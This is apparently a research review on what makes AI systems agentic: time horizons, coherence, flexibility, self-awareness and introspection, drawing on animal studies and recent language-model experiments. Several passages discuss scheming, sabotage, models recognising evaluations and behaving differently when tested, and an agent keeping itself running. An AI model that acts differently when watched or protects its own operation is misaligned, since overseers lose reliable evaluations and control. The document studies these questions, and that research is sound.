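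A system can finish a long task without being very patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, it values a reward 20 steps away at about a millionth of its full value. That is still more than zero, so the system will work to the end if the work carries no penalty and the only alternative is to do nothing. It would quit if offered a trivial immediate reward instead. And a system that patiently finishes a month-long project may be indifferent to everything that happens a minute after the project ends.

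Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) questions a similar inference. It argues that a task can require "long-term optimization power in some sense" without requiring an AI that itself optimises for long-term goals. Carlsmith's example is AI help with safety research, such as studying how neural networks work or monitoring other systems. The research has a long-term purpose, but he thinks AIs could do a lot of it without having long-term goals themselves, because the people in charge can be the ones who care about that purpose. He also acknowledges a case that safety work is pushing developers towards models with long-term goals, including goals that extend beyond the "episode", roughly the stretch of activity over which training rewards a model. Whether training on long tasks tends to produce such goals is a separate question from whether the tasks require them.

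Conversely, an AI could care a great deal about the next century but be too unreliable to finish an hour's work.

A better test of scale would make a system trade a benefit now against one that arrives after its task is over. Researchers could let a coding system choose between a quick fix and a slower one that would save other programmers 50 hours next year, without scoring it on which one it picks. The system might choose the slower fix only because it has learned that good programmers write tidy code, so in some trials the researchers would also have to tell it that the company will delete the program next week. If it still chose the slower fix in those trials, its choice probably didn't depend much on the benefit to next year's programmers.

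## Coherence and flexibility

A coding system whose goals include helping next year's programmers can still fail to help them. It may drop the goal halfway through the job, which is a failure of coherence, or keep trying a method that has stopped working, which is a failure of flexibility. Although coherence involves staying the same and flexibility involves changing, a system can have both traits by keeping its goal while varying its methods.

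### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers were describing goal-directed behaviour in roughly these terms by the mid-twentieth century. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, take two signs of it from Sommerhoff (1950) and Ernest Nagel (1979). Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to find such a course from many starting points. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship is persistent because it turns back towards the ship if a passing pod of whales draws it away, and plastic because it can reach the ship from the south or from the west.

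A ball in a bowl also has both traits, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push and gets there from anywhere on the side. Nagel excluded the ball by requiring internal parts that respond to one another and correct for deviations, as the torpedo's do when a change in the sound turns its rudder. In 1959, Israel Scheffler raised a different problem for theories that rely on feedback from the goal. They can't account for searches for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail, because a nonexistent object can't provide feedback.

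McShea's own theory explains goal-directedness by something outside the system. In his view, goal-directed things move within a larger "field" that guides them back when they stray. The field might be the chemical gradient around a bacterium's food, or the surface of a wall that someone gropes along to find a light switch in the dark. Ngo's approach is very different because it defines goal-directedness by how a system thinks.

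Lee and McShea put the search for a definition on hold and tried to measure persistence and plasticity separately. Suppose that G of a system's N moves take it closer to the goal, and that a random move would do so with probability R. Its persistence is then:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that only moves closer to the goal scores 1. Plasticity is 1/S, where S is the slope of a straight line fitted to the length of the system's path against its starting distance from the goal. A system that always heads straight for the goal scores 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds five metres to the path, the score is 0.2.

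This kind of plasticity is narrower than Ngo's flexibility, which depends on whether the system changes its plan when circumstances change. The plasticity depends on how direct the route is, so a machine with a single method that always worked would have perfect plasticity without ever needing to change its plan.

Lee and McShea tried their measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them, and on a person who moved one finger over a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath.

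| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the finish line |
| One person, 40 searches | mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.18 |

The bacteria have low persistence and high plasticity, and the person has the reverse. Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, so goal-directedness may be a composite, as some psychologists think intelligence is. But they also say that comparing the two species means little because the experiments were so different. Without that comparison, it is hard to see how the table supports independence.

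The set-ups probably explain much of the pattern. The person could feel the heat only within about four grid squares, or 10 cm, and searched blindly until then, which made the paths long. The plasticity score for the bacteria includes only those that reached the finish line while the researchers were tracking them. Lee and McShea see no reason to think this biases the slope, but it tends to leave out bacteria that wandered.

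A simple case suggests that the omission could matter a lot. Suppose a system takes equal steps along a line, each with probability p of going towards the goal. It gets closer by an average of 2p − 1 step lengths per step. From d steps away, it needs d/(2p − 1) steps on average, so its plasticity is 2p − 1. Its persistence is also 2p − 1, because R is ½. The two measures differ only if the steps vary in length or the system's bias towards the goal varies along the way. If the bacteria had moved like this, a persistence of 0.04 would have produced a slope of 25. The measured slopes were 1.4 and 2.0. Part of this gap reflects how the bacteria move, since *E. coli* swims further in one go when the concentration is rising, but leaving out the bacteria that wandered off may account for much of it.

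### The wasp that repeats itself

The usual example of persistence without flexibility is the *Sphex* wasp, the source of the word "sphexish", which Ngo uses. The female paralyses a cricket, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside briefly to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, she repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for this sort of mindless routine, and Daniel Dennett used the story in his books for 30 years.

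Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times without any change in her behaviour. But in a second colony of the same species, Fabre found that the wasps learned after a few trials to drag the cricket straight in. A third colony behaved like the first. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American *Sphex* on three occasions, and each time she skipped the inspection after four to seven repeats.

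The contrary evidence disappeared in the retelling. In a 1931 popular science book, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty repeats and the Peckhams' different result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book among his references but retold only the forty repeats in 1963. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the claim harder to check. Dennett, Hofstadter and many others then relied on Wooldridge.

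Keijzer found that later experiments had mixed results as well. One of the most thorough was part of a five-year study that Jane Brockmann published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey up to fifteen times:

- Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time.
- Ten broke the loop and dragged the prey in.
- Five gave up looking for it.
- Four did not finish for other reasons.

If the wasps' goal is to stock the nest, this test produced three profiles. Twelve wasps kept both the goal and the method, ten kept the goal but changed the method, and five dropped the goal, at least for that cricket. The wasps that never varied were inflexible but also extremely persistent, because they resumed the task after every disturbance.

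It is less clear that the ten wasps were pursuing a goal. The urge to inspect may weaken with repetition, in which case a wasp would eventually skip the inspection without understanding its purpose. An observation by Walter Teschner is harder to explain this way, although it covers only one wasp on one occasion. The wasp, from another genus, *Ammophila*, had dug her nest on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding down before she could turn round and grab it. After six failures, she took it by the middle, dragged it above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

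The repetition may also be less stupid than it looks. Some *Ammophila* wasps turn round inside the burrow, so a wasp that skips that visit has to learn to turn another way. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly a useful response to prey that can get stuck in the entrance.

Wasps can also be inflexible in this test and flexible elsewhere. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends studied an *Ammophila* species that repeated the inspection up to twenty times. But the same species looks after several nests at once. The wasp visits each nest, checks the larva and the remaining food, and adjusts how many caterpillars she brings, sometimes a day later. Baerends showed this by changing the number of caterpillars in plaster nests. So a single flexibility score would be misleading even for one species. A rat's consequentialism varies between tasks in a similar way.

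### Kinds of coherence

Coherence has a further complication, because people use the word for at least four kinds of agreement.

| Kind of coherence | What has to agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Across parts | components acting at the same time | an office's heating and air conditioning run against each other |
| Over time | earlier and later stages of one attempt | someone goes to the kitchen for scissors and comes back with a sandwich |
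| Across repeated attempts | separate attempts at the same task | a model gives a different answer each time it gets the same question |
| Among preferences | the rankings behind an agent's choices | someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |

A system can easily have one kind of coherence without another. The office may waste energy in the same way every day, which makes it coherent across attempts but not across parts. The person with the odd taste in drinks may also be reliable. They will pay a penny to swap juice for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea, and a third to swap tea for juice, ending up with the original drink and three pence less, and they would do the same tomorrow. Someone else's preferences might be consistent with one another each morning but change from day to day.

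The difference between coherence over time and coherence across attempts is particularly important for AI. A model might choose at random, at the start of each job, whether to finish the work or sabotage it, and then pursue that goal throughout. It would be coherent within each job but not across jobs, and it would clearly be dangerous. Another model might start every job well but always abandon it at the same point, which would make it coherent across jobs but not within them.

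Ngo's trait covers coherence across parts and, to some extent, over time, but he doesn't require separate attempts to agree. Reber's patients, who said they wanted a food less but chose it as often as before, arguably lacked coherence across parts. Lee and McShea suggest measuring "stick-to-it-iveness", or how constant a system's persistence is, which is close to coherence over time. Their persistence score averages over moves, so it can't distinguish a system that is moderately persistent throughout from one that is fully persistent for half the time and then drifts.

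### Are smarter things less coherent?

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory of intelligence. It holds that as things become more intelligent, they tend to behave less coherently, in that a single goal describes their behavior less well. He supported it with a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities between them, including AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five other people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis.

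The entities that one group considered more intelligent were generally those the other group considered less coherent. This held separately for living creatures, AI models and human organisations.

These are the impressions of eleven people, and the question may have favoured simple entities. Raters had to consider, among other things, how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising "a single fixed utility function", and such an explanation is easy to give for an organism that does very little. A calculator is extremely coherent by the same standard, although Ngo gives it a low mark. The raters also probably knew far more about the contradictions of famous people than about those of animals.

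### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, tried to test the theory by experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave AI models the same task many times and divided the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average.

error = bias² + variance

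error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues add up the variance on all the questions in a set and divide it by the total error. A score of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent. They compare high bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and high variance to an industrial accident.

Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of the formula based on cross-entropy, a measure of error for probabilities. They report similar patterns with squared error, which is easier to work out by hand. Suppose a question has four options, with A written as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. If A is correct, the error of an answer is its squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0 for A and 1² + 1² = 2 for any other option.

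| Answers over many attempts | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Each option equally often | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A model that is nearly always right counts as much more incoherent than one that guesses at random. If a model answers A, the right answer, with probability p and B the rest of the time, its error is 2(1 − p) and its bias² is 2(1 − p)². Its error-incoherence therefore equals p, which is also its accuracy, so a model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99. This makes the score a very poor measure of coherence in the ordinary sense, in which the model that always says B is the most coherent of the three and the nearly perfect model is second.

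Hägele and colleagues reply, in effect, that the score is meant to describe what a model's errors are like, not how many it makes. They state that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. The score can, however, distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Two models might each get 90% on a test of 100 questions. One has a 10% chance of error on every question, always towards the same wrong option, and scores 0.9. The other gets the same 90 questions right every time and always gives the same wrong answers to the other ten, so it scores 0. This difference would matter to anyone trying to fix the errors.

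### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, which they used at several sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They did the work in the summer of 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge.
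- SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix 500 real software problems. The error is the share of automated tests that its code fails.
- Questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as being disconnected, with and without a choice of answers.

Each question had at least 30 attempts. For GPQA and MMLU, these were three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

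The clearest result is that, on all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Open-ended questions about attitudes have no correct answer to define bias, so the researchers measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. This variation also generally rose with length. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

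Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts at a GPQA question into those longer and shorter than the median, and split SWE-bench attempts the same way by number of actions. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, even though the two groups had similar average accuracy.

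This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. An attempt may run long because the model has already run into difficulty. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. We would expect it to rise if length were the cause. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to detect and correct its mistakes.

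The results for model size are more mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Results for the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families were broadly similar, except that Llama 3 didn't show the rise on the hardest questions. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

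Error-incoherence may rise on hard questions just because larger models start to get some of them right. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence is 0. If a larger model gives that answer half the time and the right answer otherwise, its error-incoherence is 0.5. This doesn't explain the fall on easy questions, or the results for reasoning length, because accuracy fell on the questions that took longer while error-incoherence rose.

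### Learning the goal before learning to reach it

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The researchers ran each one for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points and looked at where it finished.

Bias here is the distance between the average finishing point and the lowest point, and variance is the spread of the finishing points. Both fell as models got larger, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

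This is good evidence that having the right target and being able to reach it are separable, at least in a very simple system. The models always chose their most likely next output, so they would follow the same path every time from the same starting point. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points rather than between repeated attempts. That makes this closer to a test of plasticity in Nagel's sense, which is whether a system can reach its goal from many starting points.

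### Different failures with the same score

More generally, the measure combines failures that have little to do with one another. Variance may come from guessing, a change in the prompt, or losing track of a long argument. Bias may come from a wrong goal or a false belief. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry rather than a wrong goal. The calculations also assume that the answer key is correct, so a model that consistently gave a right answer where the key was wrong would look biased.

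Hägele and colleagues partly address guessing by letting Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models assign a probability to each option, instead of choosing one, in their main multiple-choice tests. With squared error, a model that picks at random has an error-incoherence of 0.5, while one that always gives every option 25% has 0, because its answers don't vary. Error-incoherence was still higher on the questions with longer reasoning, so forced guessing can't be the whole explanation.

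In theory, they also divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They don't measure these separately, and they believe the second was negligible in their tasks. That assumption is reasonable for exam questions, but it means the experiments give a model few opportunities to pursue a bad objective consistently. They accept that they need tasks with well-defined targets, and that measuring open-ended or hidden goals remains unsolved.

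Averaging shows how little the score may depend on a model's goals. If one averages several answers, variance falls in proportion to the number of answers and bias stays the same. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 answers. For the model that is right nine times in ten, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to about 0.006 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to about 0.22. Nothing about the underlying model would have changed. (This is also hard to do with actions in the world, since an agent usually can't go back and try again.)

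Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently instead of pursuing a stable wrong goal. That would not necessarily make them safer. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This is a failure of coherence over time, similar to the "goal neglect" of some patients with brain damage, who understand a goal but don't act on it. The error-incoherence measure would detect this failure only if it happened on some shifts and not others. If the AI got distracted on every shift, with the same result each time, its error-incoherence would be 0.

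## Self-awareness

An AI that runs a power plant could stick to its goal and adapt its methods well but still lack self-awareness in Ngo's sense. Its model of the plant might include the reactor, the pumps and the grid, but not the computer it runs on. It could then plan to shut down a generator without accounting for the loss of its own power.

This trait concerns what a system represents and implies nothing about whether the system is conscious. It also differs from three other kinds of self-knowledge:

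| Kind | What the system knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (Ngo's trait) | that it is part of the world its actions affect | "If I close this program, I will stop running" |
| Situational awareness | what it is and where it is running | "I am a language model, and this looks like a test" |
| Introspection | its own current internal states | "I was about to say a different word" |
| Self-modelling | how it tends to behave | "I usually take the gamble" |

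The distinction between introspection and self-modelling comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which uses "introspection" only for access to internal states. For example, people can know from experience that they get irritable when hungry without noticing that they are irritable now.

### Does planning need a self-model?

A chess program represents its moves and their effects on the board, but not the machine it runs on. This doesn't make it play worse, because nothing on the board can damage the machine, and the rules guarantee the program another turn until the game ends.

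Outside games, there is no such guarantee. Suppose a delivery robot has ten days to deliver as many parcels as it can, and must choose one route for all ten days. A flooded underpass would let it deliver 10 parcels a day, but each day of driving through the water has a 20% chance of ruining its motor by the evening. A dry road would allow 6 a day. If the robot's model covers roads and parcels but not its own motor, it predicts 100 parcels by the underpass and 60 by the dry road, so the underpass looks better. If the model includes the motor, the expected total for the underpass drops to about 45, and the robot takes the dry road.

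*AGI safety from first principles* points out that an agent able to modify itself has an incentive to become more goal-directed, because this would help it achieve its goals. But a planner can discover that incentive only if it is self-aware enough to represent changes to itself.

But a system can protect itself without a self-model. The robot's designers could penalise it for entering water, and it would learn to avoid floods without representing what water does to motors. This training wouldn't protect it from a danger the designers hadn't thought of, such as a thief. So a self-model isn't necessary for planning, or for avoiding familiar dangers. It matters when a system has to work out, in a new situation, that staying in operation is a means to its goal. The usual arguments from instrumental convergence assume that an AI can do this.

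The robot needs very little self-knowledge to choose the dry road. It doesn't have to know what it is thinking or who built it. But most experiments on language models test the other three kinds of self-knowledge.

### Describing one's own behaviour

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to behave in a particular way, such as taking risky gambles, without describing the behaviour to them. The models trained to take risky gambles could describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk, which is an example of self-modelling.

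Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the set-ups on open models, changing only a small part of a single layer. The share of answers that counted as self-aware was:

- 100% for a model trained to take risky gambles
- 85% for a model trained to write insecure code
- 66% and 56% for models trained to manoeuvre someone into saying "ring" or "spring" without saying it themselves.

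These high rates may have a mundane explanation. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. A pattern that makes anything related to risk more prominent might lead a model both to pick the gamble and to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Researchers could test this by asking the model about other people's preferences and checking whether those answers also shift.

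The patterns for risk and for insecure code were also almost unrelated, and adding one of them produced few self-aware answers about the other behaviour. This is evidence against a general ability to look up one's own habits. The experiment tested only whether models can describe their behaviour, so it doesn't show that they use those descriptions when making choices.

A model can choose without them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random preferences over five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care about the price and noise of washing machines. Training showed the model which option was right but not the preferences behind it. The researchers then asked the model how much weight a character gave to each attribute, and compared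 its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model was already choosing well by preferences it could barely describe. Its reports later became fairly accurate, although nobody had trained it to make them. In a separate comparison, smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately.

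Atkinson and colleagues also looked at which layers of the network mattered for choosing and for reporting. In models that reported accurately, both depended most on the same layer. In the others, choosing depended most on a later layer. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices, and that a model can store preferences where they can affect its choices but not its reports. The preferences belong to made-up characters such as Gregor Samsa, though, so the model may be describing a character rather than itself.

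Reber's patients had the opposite problem. They could report wanting a food less but kept choosing it. Brains and language models are too different for the two cases to count as a double dissociation, but both show that a system's reports can be a poor guide to what controls its choices.

### Noticing a planted thought

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested introspection more directly by planting "thoughts" in Claude models. He found the pattern of activity for a concept such as bread by recording a model's activity when someone asked about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

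To succeed, the model had to report detecting a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. This order matters because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The production models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

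Even a correct answer may involve less self-knowledge than it seems to. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections and Llama up to 32%, but neither named the concept correctly more than 14% of the time. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is odd and then guess what it is.

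Some of the detections may just reflect a tendency to say yes. At one of the better settings, Qwen with an injected thought also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect, because at the better settings Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to either of these claims.

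Other results suggest that models notice more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that suppressing the internal pattern behind refusals raised detection in the model Gemma3-27B from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. These rates depend on a model's willingness to report as well as its ability to notice, which makes it hard to give a model a single score for introspection.

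One of Lindsey's experiments shows a model using information about its earlier states. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually called the answer an accident. If he had injected the model's internal pattern for "bread" while it was reading the original sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant the answer, and even made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect. So the model apparently checks what it said against what it had been about to say. This is real but narrow introspection, and the model was easily fooled.

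Lindsey adds that his results might count as evidence for access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but that they don't address subjective experience.

### Recognising a test

The most studied part of situational awareness is whether a model can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

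Models can tell test transcripts from real ones fairly reliably, but this may involve no self-knowledge. A person could sort the same transcripts by looking for artificial wording. The models also responded to the style of the AI that produced each transcript. In a comparison of six models, all six, including those from other companies, rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like.

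Li and colleagues separate a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer, and they measure only the ability. For the tendency, they cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. The model may have become better at recognising tests, more inclined to mention them, or both.

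*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models represented internally with what they wrote. A simple probe of each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same kind of scale. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's stated awareness never exceeded 0.19.

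That correlation is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks, because the models so rarely mentioned being tested. The model that mentioned it most often showed any sign of awareness in only 6.1% of its responses. Even if those had all been responses to the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like, the rank correlation would have been only about 0.41. For the model that mentioned it least often, at 0.17%, the maximum is about 0.07. The better evidence for a gap is that the models represented the difference but hardly ever mentioned it.

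There is some evidence that models act on this information. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how it behaved on safety tests. This goes further than the evidence for the other kinds of self-knowledge, which covers only what models report about themselves.

Behaving better in tests still doesn't establish Ngo's trait. A model may do this out of habit, because training rewarded good behaviour in similar-looking text, or it may expect the result to affect what happens to it. A version of the devaluation test could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could leave every sign of a test in place but convince the model that nobody will ever see the result. If the model behaves well only because of what the result would lead to, its behaviour should change.

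### A model of the world without the model in it

Ngo imagined a language model whose third-person training data left it out of its own model of the world. The closest real systems are base models, which have learned only to predict text, and they do badly at introspection. None of those Lindsey tested reported an injected thought more often when there was one than when there wasn't. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one. Another model, Olmo, still couldn't tell the difference after learning to imitate good answers, but could after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

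This fits Ngo's reasoning, since predicting other people's text gives a model little practice at reporting on itself. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) makes a similar point about facts researchers can check, such as which of a model's 256 specialised sub-networks ranked highest for a given word. Models can't normally report these facts because they never observe their internal states during training, but Geiping found that they could learn to.

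But a model may represent something it doesn't report. Heidari and colleagues found that their probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones even in Olmo's base models. The probe did better after the model had learned to imitate good answers, and changed little after that. One kind of self-knowledge therefore seems to appear before another, though the two studies used slightly different versions of Olmo. The comparison is also uneven, because one study read the model's internal activity while the other relied on its answers. And a base model that separates maths problems from chat may represent only the type of document, not that it is being tested.

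None of this directly tests whether a base model represents itself as part of the world. A model could know a great deal about language models without representing that it is one, just as someone with amnesia could read their own biography without realising it is about them.

Ngo's suggestion is less plausible for models that act. A coding agent that edits a file, runs the program and reads the error message gets constant evidence that its outputs change things. But it could learn this and still, like the chess program, represent the effects of its actions without representing the machine that produces them. To test this, researchers could ask an agent to close every program on a computer, including an unlabelled one that keeps the agent running. An agent that investigated the unlabelled program and left it until last, so that it could finish the job, would be treating itself as part of the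 world.

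## Staged accounts of agency in evolution and animal cognition

An animal's abilities are mostly modifications of what its ancestors could do, whereas a coding agent may lack self-awareness simply because its training didn't produce it. Several authors have concluded that agency evolved in stages, each adding to the last. If they are right, traits that look independent on a list will appear in animals only in a certain order.

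### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares great apes with young children, gives the most developed account of this kind in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He models agency on feedback systems such as thermostats, and he thinks any animal or machine that acts intelligently by itself needs this structure. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that agency evolves where an animal's surroundings are too unpredictable for instinct alone. All squirrels bury nuts, for example, but natural selection can't determine in advance where a particular squirrel should bury a particular nut.

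Tomasello distinguishes four kinds of agent by how they control their behaviour, and summarises the scheme in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024).

| Kind of agent | Living example | Control of behaviour | Pressure that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | lizards | one tier, which decides whether or not to perform an action | catching insects that move unpredictably |
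| Intentional | squirrels | an executive tier, which imagines several actions and picks one | competition with other animals, including group members |
| Rational, or metacognitive | chimpanzees | a further tier, which monitors and corrects the executive tier | competition for fruit that grows in scattered clumps |
| Socially normative | humans | partners and groups, which regulate their members by shared standards | having to collaborate to get food |

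(All four kinds have goals. Tomasello uses "goal-directed" as the name of the simplest.)

emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, part of a blog series on the book, illustrates the difference between lizards and squirrels. A lizard that sees a cricket either goes for it or doesn't. If a snake appears, the lizard freezes and then makes a new decision about whether to run, without ever weighing two actions against each other. A squirrel that sees a nut on a lower branch looks at the nut, then at the trunk, then back at the nut. Tomasello thinks it is comparing a jump with the longer route down the trunk.

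According to Tomasello, apes can also examine their own decisions. emptywheel's *Great Apes as Rational Agents* (2023) describes an experiment in which apes earned rewards for standing blocks on end. When the researchers added a block with a hidden weight that made it fall over, the apes often stopped to inspect it. Tomasello thinks they had noticed their usual method failing and were looking for the reason. A simpler possibility is that the block surprised them.

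Humans add shared goals. When chimpanzees catch a monkey, each grabs as much meat as it can, whether or not it took part in the hunt. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* reports that children as young as three, given a task for two people, agree to do it together. Tomasello traces this to early humans who could get good food only with a partner, so anyone who kept all the food would soon have had nobody to hunt with.

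Tomasello places animals that he does not consider agents at all, such as the nematode worm *C. elegans*, below the lizards. He describes the worm as moving about while food either enters its mouth or doesn't. This seems to underrate the worm, which follows chemical gradients towards food. If a thermostat is the model for agency, it is hard to see why the worm would not qualify.

### Dennett's creatures and the philosophers' imaginary ones

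Daniel Dennett had already proposed four stages of his own, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). His concern is how a creature finds out which actions work. Suppose that each of the following comes across a poisonous berry:

- A Darwinian creature has fixed behaviour, so it eats the berry or leaves it according to how it was born. Natural selection removes the ones that eat it.
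- A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries things and repeats whatever earns a reward. It eats the berry once, and if it survives, it doesn't do so again.
- A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tries out actions in its head first. It may predict that the berry will make it ill and never touch it.
- A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also thinks with tools it gets from its culture, such as words. It can look the berry up in a book.

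The step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures is close to the difference between habitual and model-based choice in rats. It also resembles Tomasello's step from lizards to squirrels. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett counts fish and even many invertebrates as Popperian to some extent, whereas Tomasello says lizards cannot compare imagined actions. They roughly agree about the order of the stages but disagree by hundreds of millions of years about when this stage began.

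Other philosophers have built up agents in stages without making any claim about history. In a lecture published in 1975, Paul Grice imagined designing simple creatures, which he called "pirots", and asked what further psychological capacities would help them survive. Michael Bratman later used the method to study planning and the will. He starts with a creature that acts on its strongest desire. Later versions can make plans and stick to them, and still later ones can also adopt policies about which desires to count as reasons when they deliberate.

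This method can explain why a capacity would be useful to a creature that already had the simpler ones. For example, a creature that makes plans would benefit from being able to resist passing temptations. But this doesn't show that the capacities evolved in that order. A real species might have evolved self-control before planning, for some unrelated purpose.

### What a staged account predicts

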